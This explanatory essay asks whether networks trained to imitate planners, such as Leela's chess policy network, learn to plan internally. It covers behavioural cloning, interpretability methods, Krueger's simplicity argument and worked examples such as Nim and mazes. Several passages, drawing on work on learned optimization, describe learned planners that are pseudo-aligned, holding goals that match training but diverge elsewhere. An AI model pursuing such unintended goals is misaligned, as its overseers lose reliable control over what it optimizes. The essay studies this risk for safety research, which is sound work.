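# Whether imitating goal-directed demonstrators produces planning inside the imitator

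## Imitation learning and what counts as planning inside a network

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded examples of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person, such as a driver or a doctor choosing treatments, or another program, such as a chess engine. Training scores the imitator, now usually a neural network, only on how closely it agrees with the demonstrator, not on how well it does the task.

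Many demonstrators plan. A chess player picks a move because of the position she expects three moves later, and a poet may build a line around the word that will end it. A network that learns to predict such choices might also learn to plan, or it might predict them by a simpler method. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued in 2019 that planning is the likely outcome, because the shortest model of a planner is itself a planner, and that some of these learned planners could have the wrong goals. Judging that argument requires precise accounts of what imitation training rewards and of what would count as planning in a network's internal computations.

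### Behavioural cloning

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which turns imitation into ordinary supervised prediction, as Foster, Block and Misra explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). An engineer collects pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. The network maps each situation to a probability for every available action. This mapping is its policy, written π(a|s). Training adjusts the network to make the following sum small:

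L(π) = Σ −log π(a|s), summed over every recorded choice (s, a)

With natural logarithms, a recorded choice to which the network gave probability 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. If a driver comes to the same junction many times and turns right on 80% of visits, a network that gives "right" a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 per visit, and one that gives it 95% has an average loss of 0.64. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the network gives "right" exactly 80%, so the network minimizes its loss by reproducing the demonstrator's habits, including the inconsistencies. This applies to bad habits as well as good ones, and Foster and colleagues let the demonstrator follow any policy, optimal or not.

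Training data can record either the action taken (a "hard label") or a whole distribution over actions (a "soft label"). Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve the term imitation learning for hard labels and call training on soft labels knowledge distillation. The difference matters little for the question of planning, because a soft label only weights each action's loss, −log π(a|s), by its target probability.

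Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, uses the same loss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Taking the action appends that token to the text. When people wrote the text, they are the demonstrators. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a later stage with the same kind of loss, as mainly imitation. Training on human preferences differs because developers sample the model's own answers and reinforce the ones that people like better.

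The formula has no term for a goal or for the future; each term concerns one choice in one situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the lack of explicit planning as one reason behavioural cloning does poorly on long tasks. Another is that small errors lead the imitator into situations the demonstrations never covered. But a network trained on this loss can still learn to plan if accurate prediction requires it.

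The theory of imitation learning doesn't settle whether the imitator plans. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a guarantee from Foster's group that if the class of networks under training includes the demonstrator's exact policy, enough data will bring the imitator's output over whole sequences arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's, regardless of sequence length. If the class does not include that policy, errors can grow with length. The guarantee covers only outputs, and two networks with the same outputs have the same loss even if their internal computations are quite different. The second case may well be the more common one when the demonstrator plans, because a network has a fixed number of layers, while a human player can think for an hour. Training then has to arrive at an approximation, which could be an abbreviated form of planning or involve no planning at all.

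### Four ways to find the same chess move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White's only winning move, knight to g6, sacrifices the knight. Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network could output "knight to g6" for very different reasons.

The network could apply *heuristics*, rules that pick an action from features of the present position. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could recognise from the geometry of the board without working out the next moves. In the puzzle, a rule that knight sacrifices tend to work when the rook, pawns and king are arranged roughly this way would be enough. That computation would not represent the pawn's capture or a rook on h4.

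*Look-ahead* means that the network represents those later moves and uses them to choose the present one. A network might pick the knight move by heuristic and also compute, as a by-product, where the rook is likely to go afterwards. This would not be look-ahead, because the forecast would not affect the decision.

Look-ahead can follow a single line of play, whereas *search* compares several lines and chooses between them according to how they end. Here, search would compare the line that starts with the knight sacrifice to those that start with White's other reasonable moves. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested for only one line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network takes several lines into account.

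A *planner* in the full sense is more general still. It takes a goal and a model of how the world responds, and returns actions that should reach the goal. If its goal were changed to keeping the knight on the board for as long as possible, it would reject knight to g6 without any retraining. A search procedure with checkmate built in could not adapt to the new goal.

The distinction between look-ahead and search matters most for Krueger's worry. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Search over chess lines qualifies if the network represents the standard by which it compares them.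 Heuristics do not qualify, and look-ahead along a single line is a doubtful case. The paper notes that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, so this is best treated as a working definition. Real networks may also mix the procedures, using heuristics in quiet positions and look-ahead in sharp ones.

### Why good play settles nothing

All four procedures produce the same move in the puzzle. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very effectively because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't optimize for anything.

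A table that listed a grandmaster's move for every position in some set would play like a planner within that set without computing anything about the future. No table could cover all of chess, so strong play in unfamiliar positions rules out pure memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a large stock of heuristics, which can also carry over to new positions. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network, which learned to copy the results of a tree search. It reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess while choosing each move in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. Even at that level of play, they treated heuristics and look-ahead as rival explanations until they had examined the network's internals.

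### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers examine a network's internals by working with its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They have three main tools for this.

A **probe** is a small model trained to read a fact from a network's activations. For the puzzle, one would run the network on thousands of similar positions, save the activations from a middle layer, and train the probe to predict from them where White will place a piece on the move after next. High accuracy on new positions shows that the layer holds information about that future move. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how work of this kind between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of what networks' activations contain, and cautions that researchers still need to think hard about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

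A probe's success can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only the mutual information between the activations and the fact being probed for. In chess, the board completely determines the best line, so a powerful enough probe could be a chess engine. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes and controls such as Jenner and colleagues' baseline, which trains the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Second, the network may never use the information that the probe finds, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems* accordingly recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods, above all interventions,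 to confirm them.

**Activation patching** is such an intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing one set of activations with the corresponding saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations carry the identity of the landmark. In chess, the two inputs would be positions that differ by a single piece, chosen so that the knight sacrifice wins in one and fails in the other.

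Patching activations from the altered input into the original tests whether they are *necessary* for the behaviour, while patching from the original into the altered input tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore it. Activations can pass one test and fail the other. If a later component needs correct signals from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it. If either signal is enough, restoring one repairs the behaviour, and corrupting only one has no visible effect.

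Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs. Comparing the Colosseum with the Louvre will miss any component that represents that both statements are about places, and the finding holds only for the kinds of input tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the transplanted activations may not fit their new context, which puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself. A large effect from patching the activations at h4 also does not establish planning. It shows that something stored there matters to the choice, but this could be a future rook move or some ordinary fact about the square.

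**Ablation** removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If the network then plays much worse, the component contributed something. Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes everything the component was doing. If removing a component stops the network from playing the knight sacrifice, that component may have carried the plan or just the position of the king.

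Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because networks partly repair themselves, so a small effect is weak evidence that a component is unused. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between parts of the input) from language models and found that a later attention layer increased its own contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70% of what the missing component had supplied. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) considers a component that has a large direct effect but is perfectly repaired when removed. It is unclear whether to call such a component irrelevant or important but backed up. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can misattribute a component's role as well as understate its importance.

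It makes sense to combine the tools. *From Approximation to Emergence* looks for cases where patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and a simpler replacement for the proposed mechanism preserves it, all on examples that were not used to form the hypothesis. Finding this pattern for the rook move to h4 would establish only look-ahead. To show search, researchers would have to identify the lines that the network rejected and demonstrate that changing their evaluation changes the choice. To show that the network is a planner, they would have to intervene on the goal and find that it forms a new plan to match.

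### Learned, decisive, and for whose goal

Each network trained on a planner's choices raises three separate questions. The first is whether the network has learned to plan. Probes can suggest an answer, and interventions can support it.

Planning can influence a network's output without determining it, so a large effect from intervening on the planning does not show that the planning controls the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found chess puzzles in which look-ahead operates normally inside the network and raises the probability of the winning move, but the last layers shift the final choice to a safer, worse move.

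An imitator is trained to predict accurately, and planning can help it do that, so its planning may serve prediction rather than the demonstrator's goal. Suppose the player to be copied is a beginner who would overlook the knight sacrifice. A network that plans in order to imitate might well compute the mate, but it would put its probability on the move the beginner would make. A network that plans in order to win would output knight to g6. If the training records come only from players strong enough to find the sacrifice, the two networks give the same answers and have the same loss. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a maze where every door in training is red, so that "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. They call a learned optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but departs from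 it elsewhere. Blue doors would reveal which objective was learned in the maze, and records from players who miss the mate would do the same for the chess imitator.

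## The argument that the shortest model of a planner is a planner

Krueger made this argument in three numbered steps in a short 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. First, if a flexible model with a reasonable preference for simplicity is trained to imitate human decisions, it should presumably learn a good approximation of the process that produces them, and that process involves planning. Second, we should not expect training to find exactly the right process. Third, imitation learning might therefore produce a planner whose goals nobody intended. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, call this the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument" and dispute its conclusion, but whether planning leads to danger is a separate question from whether the imitator plans.

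Krueger addressed that narrower matter in a one-sentence summary he added to the top of the post: "a competent imitator should recover an (approximate) planning (i.e. optimization) process". He also noted that people are only one example of a suitable demonstrator. Any system would do, including a chess engine, if planning over a long horizon is arguably a good model of how it makes decisions.

Many different processes could have produced the same decisions, so Krueger relies on simplicity to identify the right one. In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, he says the core of his argument comes from an intuition about simplicity priors, which favour simpler models before any data come in. He expects such a prior to favour something like a planning process over something like a lookup table.

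### A million mazes

Description length gives this intuition a number. The cost of a model M has two parts, the bits needed to write the model down and the bits needed to record the demonstrator's choices for someone who already has the model:

total(M) = length(M) + Σ −log₂ π(a|s)

The second part is the behavioural cloning loss with logarithms in base 2. A choice to which the model gave probability 1/2 takes one bit to record, and a choice to which it gave probability 1 takes none. A lookup table of everything the demonstrator did has a very large first part and no second part, whereas a model that guesses at random has almost no first part and a very large second part. Krueger claims that when the demonstrator plans, a planner makes the total small.

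Hubinger and colleagues make the same case in terms of compression. They argue that training methods are generally biased towards simpler models, and that a learned optimizer is a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out, because the network only has to encode how to search for good actions, not the actions themselves. In their maze example, writing down every turn of a long and complicated route takes many bits, but a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If training selected for short programs, it might therefore produce a general maze-solver even from a training set of one maze.

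Suppose a demonstrator solves one million mazes. Each route has 50 turns, and each turn is in one of four directions, which takes two bits to record. A table of the routes takes 1,000,000 × 50 × 2 = 100 million bits, not counting the bits needed to tell the mazes apart. A general path-finder, which works outwards from the entrance until it reaches the exit and then traces the route back, takes only a few thousand bits. If it takes 4,000, it is 25,000 times shorter than the table, and it would already be the shorter model with 41 mazes. With one maze, it is shorter only if the route has more than 2,000 turns, which is why Hubinger and colleagues specify that their single maze must be long.

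The argument still works if the demonstrator plans imperfectly. If she takes an odd route in 1% of the mazes, the imitator can combine the path-finder with a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 20 bits to identify one maze in a million and 100 bits to record the route, so 10,000 exceptions add 1.2 million bits. The total is still about 80 times shorter than the full table. In this case the shortest model of an imperfect planner is a planner with a list of corrections, which is one way to read Krueger's "approximate".

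The saving in length comes from regularity in the task. Hubinger and colleagues expect compression to matter most where the details vary widely but the high-level features stay the same. Go, chess and shogi have vast numbers of positions, but one general strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, does well in all three games. A classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to gain anything from compression. Likewise, if a demonstrator chose her routes by rolling dice, a path-finder would not shorten the record of them.

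But these figures compare a planner only with a table, which is the easiest alternative to beat. They show that a good imitator of a varied demonstrator has to use some general structure, but not that this structure has to be planning.

### Tuning during training or searching at run time

Hubinger and colleagues also make an argument based on the variety of situations rather than on length. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidate policies. Training supplies P bits, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. These can go toward tuning the network's responses directly, or toward building a search procedure into the network that applies x bits of its own whenever the network runs. Building a procedure of that strength takes f(x) bits.

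The environment contains N instances, and each one needs a completely different policy. Training must spread its remaining effort over all of them, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. The search procedure can put its full x bits into whichever instance comes up. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training will settle on the value of x that makes the sum largest:

x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P = 1000 and f(x) = 20x, and suppose the network is too small to support a search stronger than x = 30. The optimization per instance is then as follows.

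| Number of instances N | Tuning only (x = 0) | Strongest search (x = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 70 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 34 |

Each bit of search removes 20/N bits of tuning from every instance and adds one bit in return. With fewer than 20 instances, the best amount of search is none, and with more than 20 it is as much as the network can hold. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection's tuning is spread over a very wide range of circumstances, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, stay simple. Animals with nervous systems can instead work out what to do in the circumstances they meet.

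The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal for imitation. The formula assumes that the instances have nothing in common. If one rule of thumb works in thousands of chess positions, those positions count as one instance for tuning, so N may be far smaller than the number of positions. The formula also assumes that a search procedure takes the same amount of training to produce in every environment, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. That may well be true of the loop at the centre of a search, but a useful search also needs information about which actions are available, what they lead to and how good the results are, and training has to supply that information separately for chess and for driving.

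Hubinger and colleagues were also thinking mainly of reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for doing the task well. An imitator of a beginner is not rewarded for playing better than the beginner, so the best x for an imitator depends on how far ahead the demonstrator looks as well as how varied the positions are.

### Predicting people who plan

Hubinger and colleagues' passage on human modelling is closer to Krueger's concern. People often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization, and it could then use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. They also suggest that predicting human behaviour might require the predictor to contain a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives for making one decision over another. They add that this could apply even to tasks that don't mention people, because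 a model of people is a good starting point for predicting training data that people generated. A language model trained on human writing is one such case.

These suggestions describe two kinds of network. One has a planning routine whose results it uses as evidence, much as a chess commentator works out what a player has probably seen before guessing her move. The other produces its output through something like the player's own deliberation. Both would contain planning and satisfy Krueger's first claim, but the planning would determine the output directly only in the second. The first would need a further step to predict what this particular player would do.

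How much planning there is to recover also depends on how often the demonstrator plans. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post Beren Millidge wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture, summarizes research in cognitive science as showing that people act almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar, when they are not concentrating or when they have several other things to do. They plan when a task is new and difficult and they have the energy for it. A large archive of ordinary human decisions would therefore consist mostly of habits, and the shortest model of it might use most of its bits to encode those habits and very few to encode planning.

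Krueger lists a related objection himself. The demonstrator may know things that the imitator cannot see, so the imitator's solution may look very different from the demonstrator's. Suppose a driver leaves the motorway early because she has remembered that she needs to collect a parcel. The recording shows the road and the steering wheel but not the parcel. A network trained on many such recordings cannot reconstruct her plan, because the goal is missing from its input. The best it can do is learn how often drivers take that exit, which does not require planning.

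### Nim, where the copy does not search

The most direct way to test the premise is to find the shortest model of the choices of a demonstrator who certainly plans. A Nim player can be such a demonstrator. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Suppose that before every move, the demonstrator searches every possible continuation to the end of the game. If a move guarantees a win, she plays it, choosing the leftmost heap if several heaps offer one. If every move loses against good play, she takes one counter from the leftmost nonempty heap. This is planning in the full sense, because she has a goal and a model of the game, and she compares all the possible futures. With five heaps of 31 counters, her search covers more than 33 million different positions.

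A well-known piece of arithmetic gives the same moves. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is losing. If some column has an odd number, she can win by changing one heap so that all the columns become even. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 the sizes are 011, 100 and 101:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
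| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column is odd. The only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which turns 011 into 001 and makes every column even. Each heap offers at most one winning move, so if the rule also includes the demonstrator's preference for the leftmost heap and her habit in lost positions, it copies her exactly in every position of every size.

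The rule uses only the current heaps. It never represents the opponent's reply or the end of the game, so by the definitions used for chess it is a heuristic, although a perfect one. If the demonstrator instead wanted the game to last as long as possible, she could run the same search with a new standard for comparing outcomes, but the arithmetic rule would be useless to her.

Programs for the exhaustive search and the arithmetic rule each fit into a few lines, and which is shorter by a few characters depends on the programming language. The rule runs much faster because it needs only one pass over the heaps. The shortest model of a planner's behaviour therefore need not plan, so Krueger's premise does not hold in general. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce an optimizer.

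Nim is a special case. A few sums can replace a search of its entire game tree, and nobody knows of a comparable rule for chess. So the premise depends on the task. The shortest model of a planner is likely to plan when no shortcut gives the same choices. Whether most tasks that people care about have such shortcuts is an open question, which theoretical work on reinforcement learning has partly addressed by studying how complicated the best policy can be when the rules of the environment are simple.

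### Simple rules with complicated policies

This research studies Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward at each step. An optimal policy earns the most total reward. A planner needs the rule and the rewards, whereas a network that has memorized the policy must store the policy itself. If the rule is simple and the policy is complicated, planning looks like the more compact option.

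*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an extreme example. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written as a string of binary digits. At each step the first digit drops off and the rest move one place to the left. The agent earns a point whenever the first digit is 1. It can leave the string alone or, for a small penalty, change the digit in place H + 1, which will reach the front H steps later. (Changing a digit sometimes carries over into its neighbours, which the proof takes into account.) The agent should change digit H + 1 whenever it is 0.

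The graph of the rule for each action has at most three straight pieces, but the graph of the optimal policy has 2^(H+1), which is more than two million when H is 20. Dong and colleagues prove that for a policy made of straight pieces to earn even 92% of the best possible reward, the number of pieces must grow exponentially with H. The networks they study compute functions made of straight pieces, so a network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many units to do well. A planner that knows the three-piece rule and searches far enough ahead can do well without such a large network.

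The optimal policy here has a one-line description, "act if digit H + 1 is 0", so a short program can follow it without looking ahead, as in Nim. The planner is compact and the stored policy is not, which seems to support Krueger strongly, but the policy is enormous only in its number of straight pieces, the measure that matters for a shallow network. A policy that is trivial to write as a program can therefore be impossible to fit into a network of fixed depth and reasonable width.

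Dong and colleagues also found the effect in randomly generated problems. Of 1,000 problems with a horizon of ten steps and rules of at most four pieces, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. A second generator, which they designed to produce rules with more fluctuation, gave optimal policies of more than 1,000 pieces 68.7% of the time. There is no reason to expect a neat digit rule for these problems, and for many of them the shortest exact description of the policy may well be the rules of the problem plus an instruction to plan.

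One of those problems also shows that imitation can be easier than learning the task from rewards. Its optimal policy has 765 pieces, while its Q-function, which gives the total reward to expect after each action, has about 40,000. A network trained by reinforcement to estimate the Q-function did not find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs, but adding three steps of planning to its estimates brought the reward close to the best possible. An imitator has to reproduce only the policy, and a two-layer network with fewer than a thousand hidden units has enough pieces for that. In this case, a network of modest size could in principle store a planner's decisions even though it could not store the Q-function behind them.

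Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that both situations can arise. They build one class of decision problems around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. A very shallow circuit can represent the rules of these problems, but finding the optimal action is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. A short program can still compute the optimal policy by trying every assignment and checking which ones work. The shortest model of a perfect player would therefore quite possibly search, but a network with a constant number of layers and a reasonable width could not run that search.

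In their other class of problems, the rules and the optimal policy are both simple and only the values are hard to compute. As in Nim, an imitator that computed the value of every option before choosing would be doing far more than imitation requires. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a gap in complexity between rules and values. They also found that in simulated physical control tasks, networks approximated the rules with consistently smaller errors than they did the Q-function. But their result doesn't cover policies, which are what matter for imitation.

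The strongest and oldest negative result comes from *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002). The paper studies factored problems, in which the state consists of many variables and the next value of each depends on only a few others. A short description can then cover a vast number of states. Earlier work had shown that computing a good policy from such a description is hard, but a compact policy might still have existed that no one could find. Allender and colleagues compare this to colouring a map-like graph with three colours, where the finished colouring is easy to write down even if it was hard to find.

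Allender and colleagues prove that, under a widely held assumption about circuits, some factored decision problems have no compact good policy. Their proof uses a conversation in which a verifier with limited computing power, called Arthur, questions an all-powerful prover, called Merlin, about whether a statement is true. They turn Arthur's internal state into the state of a decision problem and Merlin's answers into the actions, with a reward if Arthur ends up convinced. A good policy then has to choose Merlin's answers. If a small circuit could do that, small circuits could also decide every question that a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. The result rules out any circuit whose size is polynomial in the size of the problem's description, even if its policy falls short of the optimum by a polynomial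 factor.

This does not prove that imitators of planners must plan. A small circuit can contain any planner that finishes quickly, so Allender and colleagues rule out compact, fast planners along with compact tables and heuristics. Their result leaves open only a short program that runs for an extremely long time. No real demonstrator plays that way, because a person or a chess engine has limited time for each move. The imitator has to copy what the demonstrator does within that limit, including its mistakes, rather than the optimal policy.

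Dong and colleagues looked for realistic environments whose optimal Q-function was too complex for a large network and found none. They tried a simulated humanoid, a robot hand that turns a cube and several robot-arm tasks. In each case, a network with enough training could represent a policy as good as the best known one. Adding planning to the network made learning more efficient but did not improve performance further once training had converged. The theorems show that heuristics in a shallow network must fail on some tasks, but these experiments give no sign that the usual robotics tasks are among them.

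### Loops, layers and what a network finds simple

Krueger's premise holds only if the training method prefers short descriptions of the demonstrator's *process*. One commenter on his post suggested that the shortest program that outputs a terabyte of human decisions might be a simulation of the whole universe, plus the location of the hard drive that stores them. This could be correct, because the laws of physics may be short to write down, but no computer could run the program and no training method would find it. Program length doesn't account for running time, and a neural network has to produce its answer after a fixed number of layers.

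The difference is clearest with loops. The 4,000-bit path-finder for mazes contains a step that extends the explored region by one square and an instruction to repeat that step until the region reaches the exit. The program contains the step only once, however many times the step runs. In an ordinary network, each layer has its own weights, and information passes through each layer once. To repeat the step 50 times, the network needs 50 layers, each with its own copy of the step, and training has to produce every copy.

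If each copy takes 4,000 bits, the path-finder grows from 4,000 to 200,000 bits. It is still 500 times shorter than the table for a million mazes, but it is now shorter only when there are more than 2,000 mazes. It also fails on any maze whose exit is more than 50 squares away. Repetition in the layers therefore weakens the compression argument without overturning it, at least when a single chain of steps is enough. Searching a game tree is harder because the number of lines of play multiplies with each turn. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 27,000 lines three turns ahead, and the network has to fit every line it considers into the same fixed amount of computation.

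Networks that share weights between steps don't need a separate copy of the weights for each step. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) describes a family of classification problems, indexed by a number k. A deep network solves problem k without error using two units in each of 2k layers. A recurrent network, which feeds its output back into the same weights, does so with three units run k times. A shallow network has an error rate of at least one in six unless its size is exponential in k. For k = 20, the deep network has 80 units and the recurrent one has three. Increasing k by one adds a repetition to the recurrent network but no new weights, just as a program can repeat a loop once more without new code.

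Hubinger and colleagues think it more plausible that training would produce an optimizer if it searched for the program with the shortest source code, but they say the matter is less clear for realistic training methods. They expect nearly all of these methods to have some simplicity bias, which may come from an explicit penalty on the weights, from constraints such as weight sharing, or from neural networks' tendency to fit simple functions to their data even without a penalty. However, a short program can compute a complicated function. Dong and colleagues' digit policy is a very short program, but the function it computes switches between two actions millions of times. If a network's bias favours functions with few switches, it favours a smoother, incorrect policy over this one.

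They also conjecture, in what they call speculation, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logical operations without loops, so it resembles an ordinary network more than a program does. If the conjecture is right, a preference for small circuits rules out planning, even though a preference for short programs encourages it. The case for planning then depends on which of these preferences the training of real networks resembles more.

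Training may also fail to find a compact planner even when the network has room for it. Gradient descent improves a network by small changes, so it needs a path to the planner along which performance rises more or less all the way. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm may need to be in place before it brings any benefit. Dong and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind with a deep model whose structure imitated repeated planning steps. The model could represent the Q-functions on which ordinary networks had failed, but it was hard to train even on their toy problem.

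Some networks can loop. A language model runs the same weights once for every token and takes its earlier output as input, so a long calculation can extend over many forward passes. Hubinger and colleagues expect that the ability to save and reuse intermediate results favours learned optimizers, because it relaxes the limit on running time. Krueger mentions that engineers could, as a safety measure, deliberately restrict the family of models to exclude solutions that look like planning.

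### Stored answers instead of search

Millidge's post describes the result of training differently. He distinguishes *direct* optimization, which computes a response to each new situation as it arises, from *amortized* optimization, which learns a mapping from situations to good responses in advance. Tree search in chess is direct, while a network that has been trained on millions of positions paired with good moves, and now produces a move in one forward pass, is amortized. The term comes from accounting, and it fits because the large initial effort of collecting solutions and training on them is spread over many later uses, each of which takes little effort.

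By this definition all behavioural cloning is amortized, whoever the demonstrator is. Millidge says that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would converge on the distribution of solutions in its training data. He also expects amortized systems to stay closer to their past behaviour in new situations, because they depend on generalizing from examples, whereas a system that searches can find a move unlike any it has made before.

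The label describes how people train and use the system, not what happens inside the network, so it doesn't count against Krueger. The mapping from situations to moves might still contain a search. Millidge recognises this and rephrases the question about learned optimizers as whether amortized training tends to create direct optimizers inside the learned mapping. For some problems, the best way to produce the right answer may be to solve the problem directly. He mentions findings that language models can learn linear regression problems from examples in their input, which might mean that they run an iterative method internally.

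He thinks that current architectures make powerful search within a single pass difficult, because the pass has a fixed length, no recurrence and no support for branching. But he says he is pretty uncertain and that larger networks or better architectures could change his assessment. His argument also concerns only powerful search. A procedure that follows two or three promising lines for a few steps needs neither unlimited depth nor much branching, and it could still improve a network's predictions of a player who looks about that far ahead.

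Hubinger and colleagues concede much of this view. Training a model uses far more computing power than any one run of it. Under those conditions, they write, it generally seems better to do most of the optimization during training and end up with a network of finely tuned heuristics. They also expect any penalty on running time to have the same effect, because it favors working out the relevant heuristics in advance.

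Hubinger and colleagues made an exception for games such as Go, chess and shogi, where they thought this approach does not scale. The best programs that they knew of had a hand-written tree search and used learned heuristics only to guide it. They reasoned that an ordinary network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Leela's policy network plays strong chess in a single forward pass, so researchers can test this prediction by examining what the network computes.

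## Leela's policy network, trained to copy the results of a tree search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a tree search with a neural network. Its developers train one part of the network, the policy network, to predict which moves the search will favour. The policy network is a good test of Krueger's argument because the search it imitates certainly plans, and chess has no known shortcut like the one for Nim. Three studies found that the policy network looks ahead in sharp positions, but that its last layers can override the result.

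### The search and its visit counts

The search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, the search keeps three numbers for every move *a* in a position *s*. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has followed it, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions found beyond it, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each pass starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest value of

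Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where c is a number that grows slowly with the visits. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it. The search then updates Q for every move along the path, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. It scores checkmates exactly, without asking the network.

Suppose that, in the puzzle where White wins by sacrificing a knight on g6, the policy network gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.05 and a quiet move 0.6. After 100 visits, the quiet move has had 50 visits and an average evaluation of 0.1, while the sacrifice has had one visit and an evaluation of 0. With c = 2, the quiet move scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 × 10/51, or about 0.34. The sacrifice scores 2 × 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.5, so the search visits it again. Once the search reaches the pawn's capture and the rook's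 checkmate, the exact win raises Q for the sacrifice, and most later visits go there.

The training target is each move's share of the visits. If the sacrifice received 600 of 800 visits, its target probability is 0.75. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these shares and the policy network's output:

L = −Σ (share of visits to a) · log π(a|s), summed over the legal moves

Leela's policy network is trained by behavioural cloning with soft labels, with the tree search as the demonstrator. The training positions come from self-play games, in which Leela plays both sides and the search chooses the moves. Sandmann and colleagues reran the search with its training settings on thousands of puzzles and found that it usually stopped after a little over 800 visits. Most visits require running the network once, so the policy network is trained to predict in one forward pass a result that took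 the search several hundred passes.

Leela's policy network imitates a search program rather than the human players that some other networks learn from, but the program also has a goal and a model of the game, and it compares possible futures. The policy network's initial move probabilities influence how often the search visits each move, so the training target reflects some of the network's existing tendencies as well as the results of planning.

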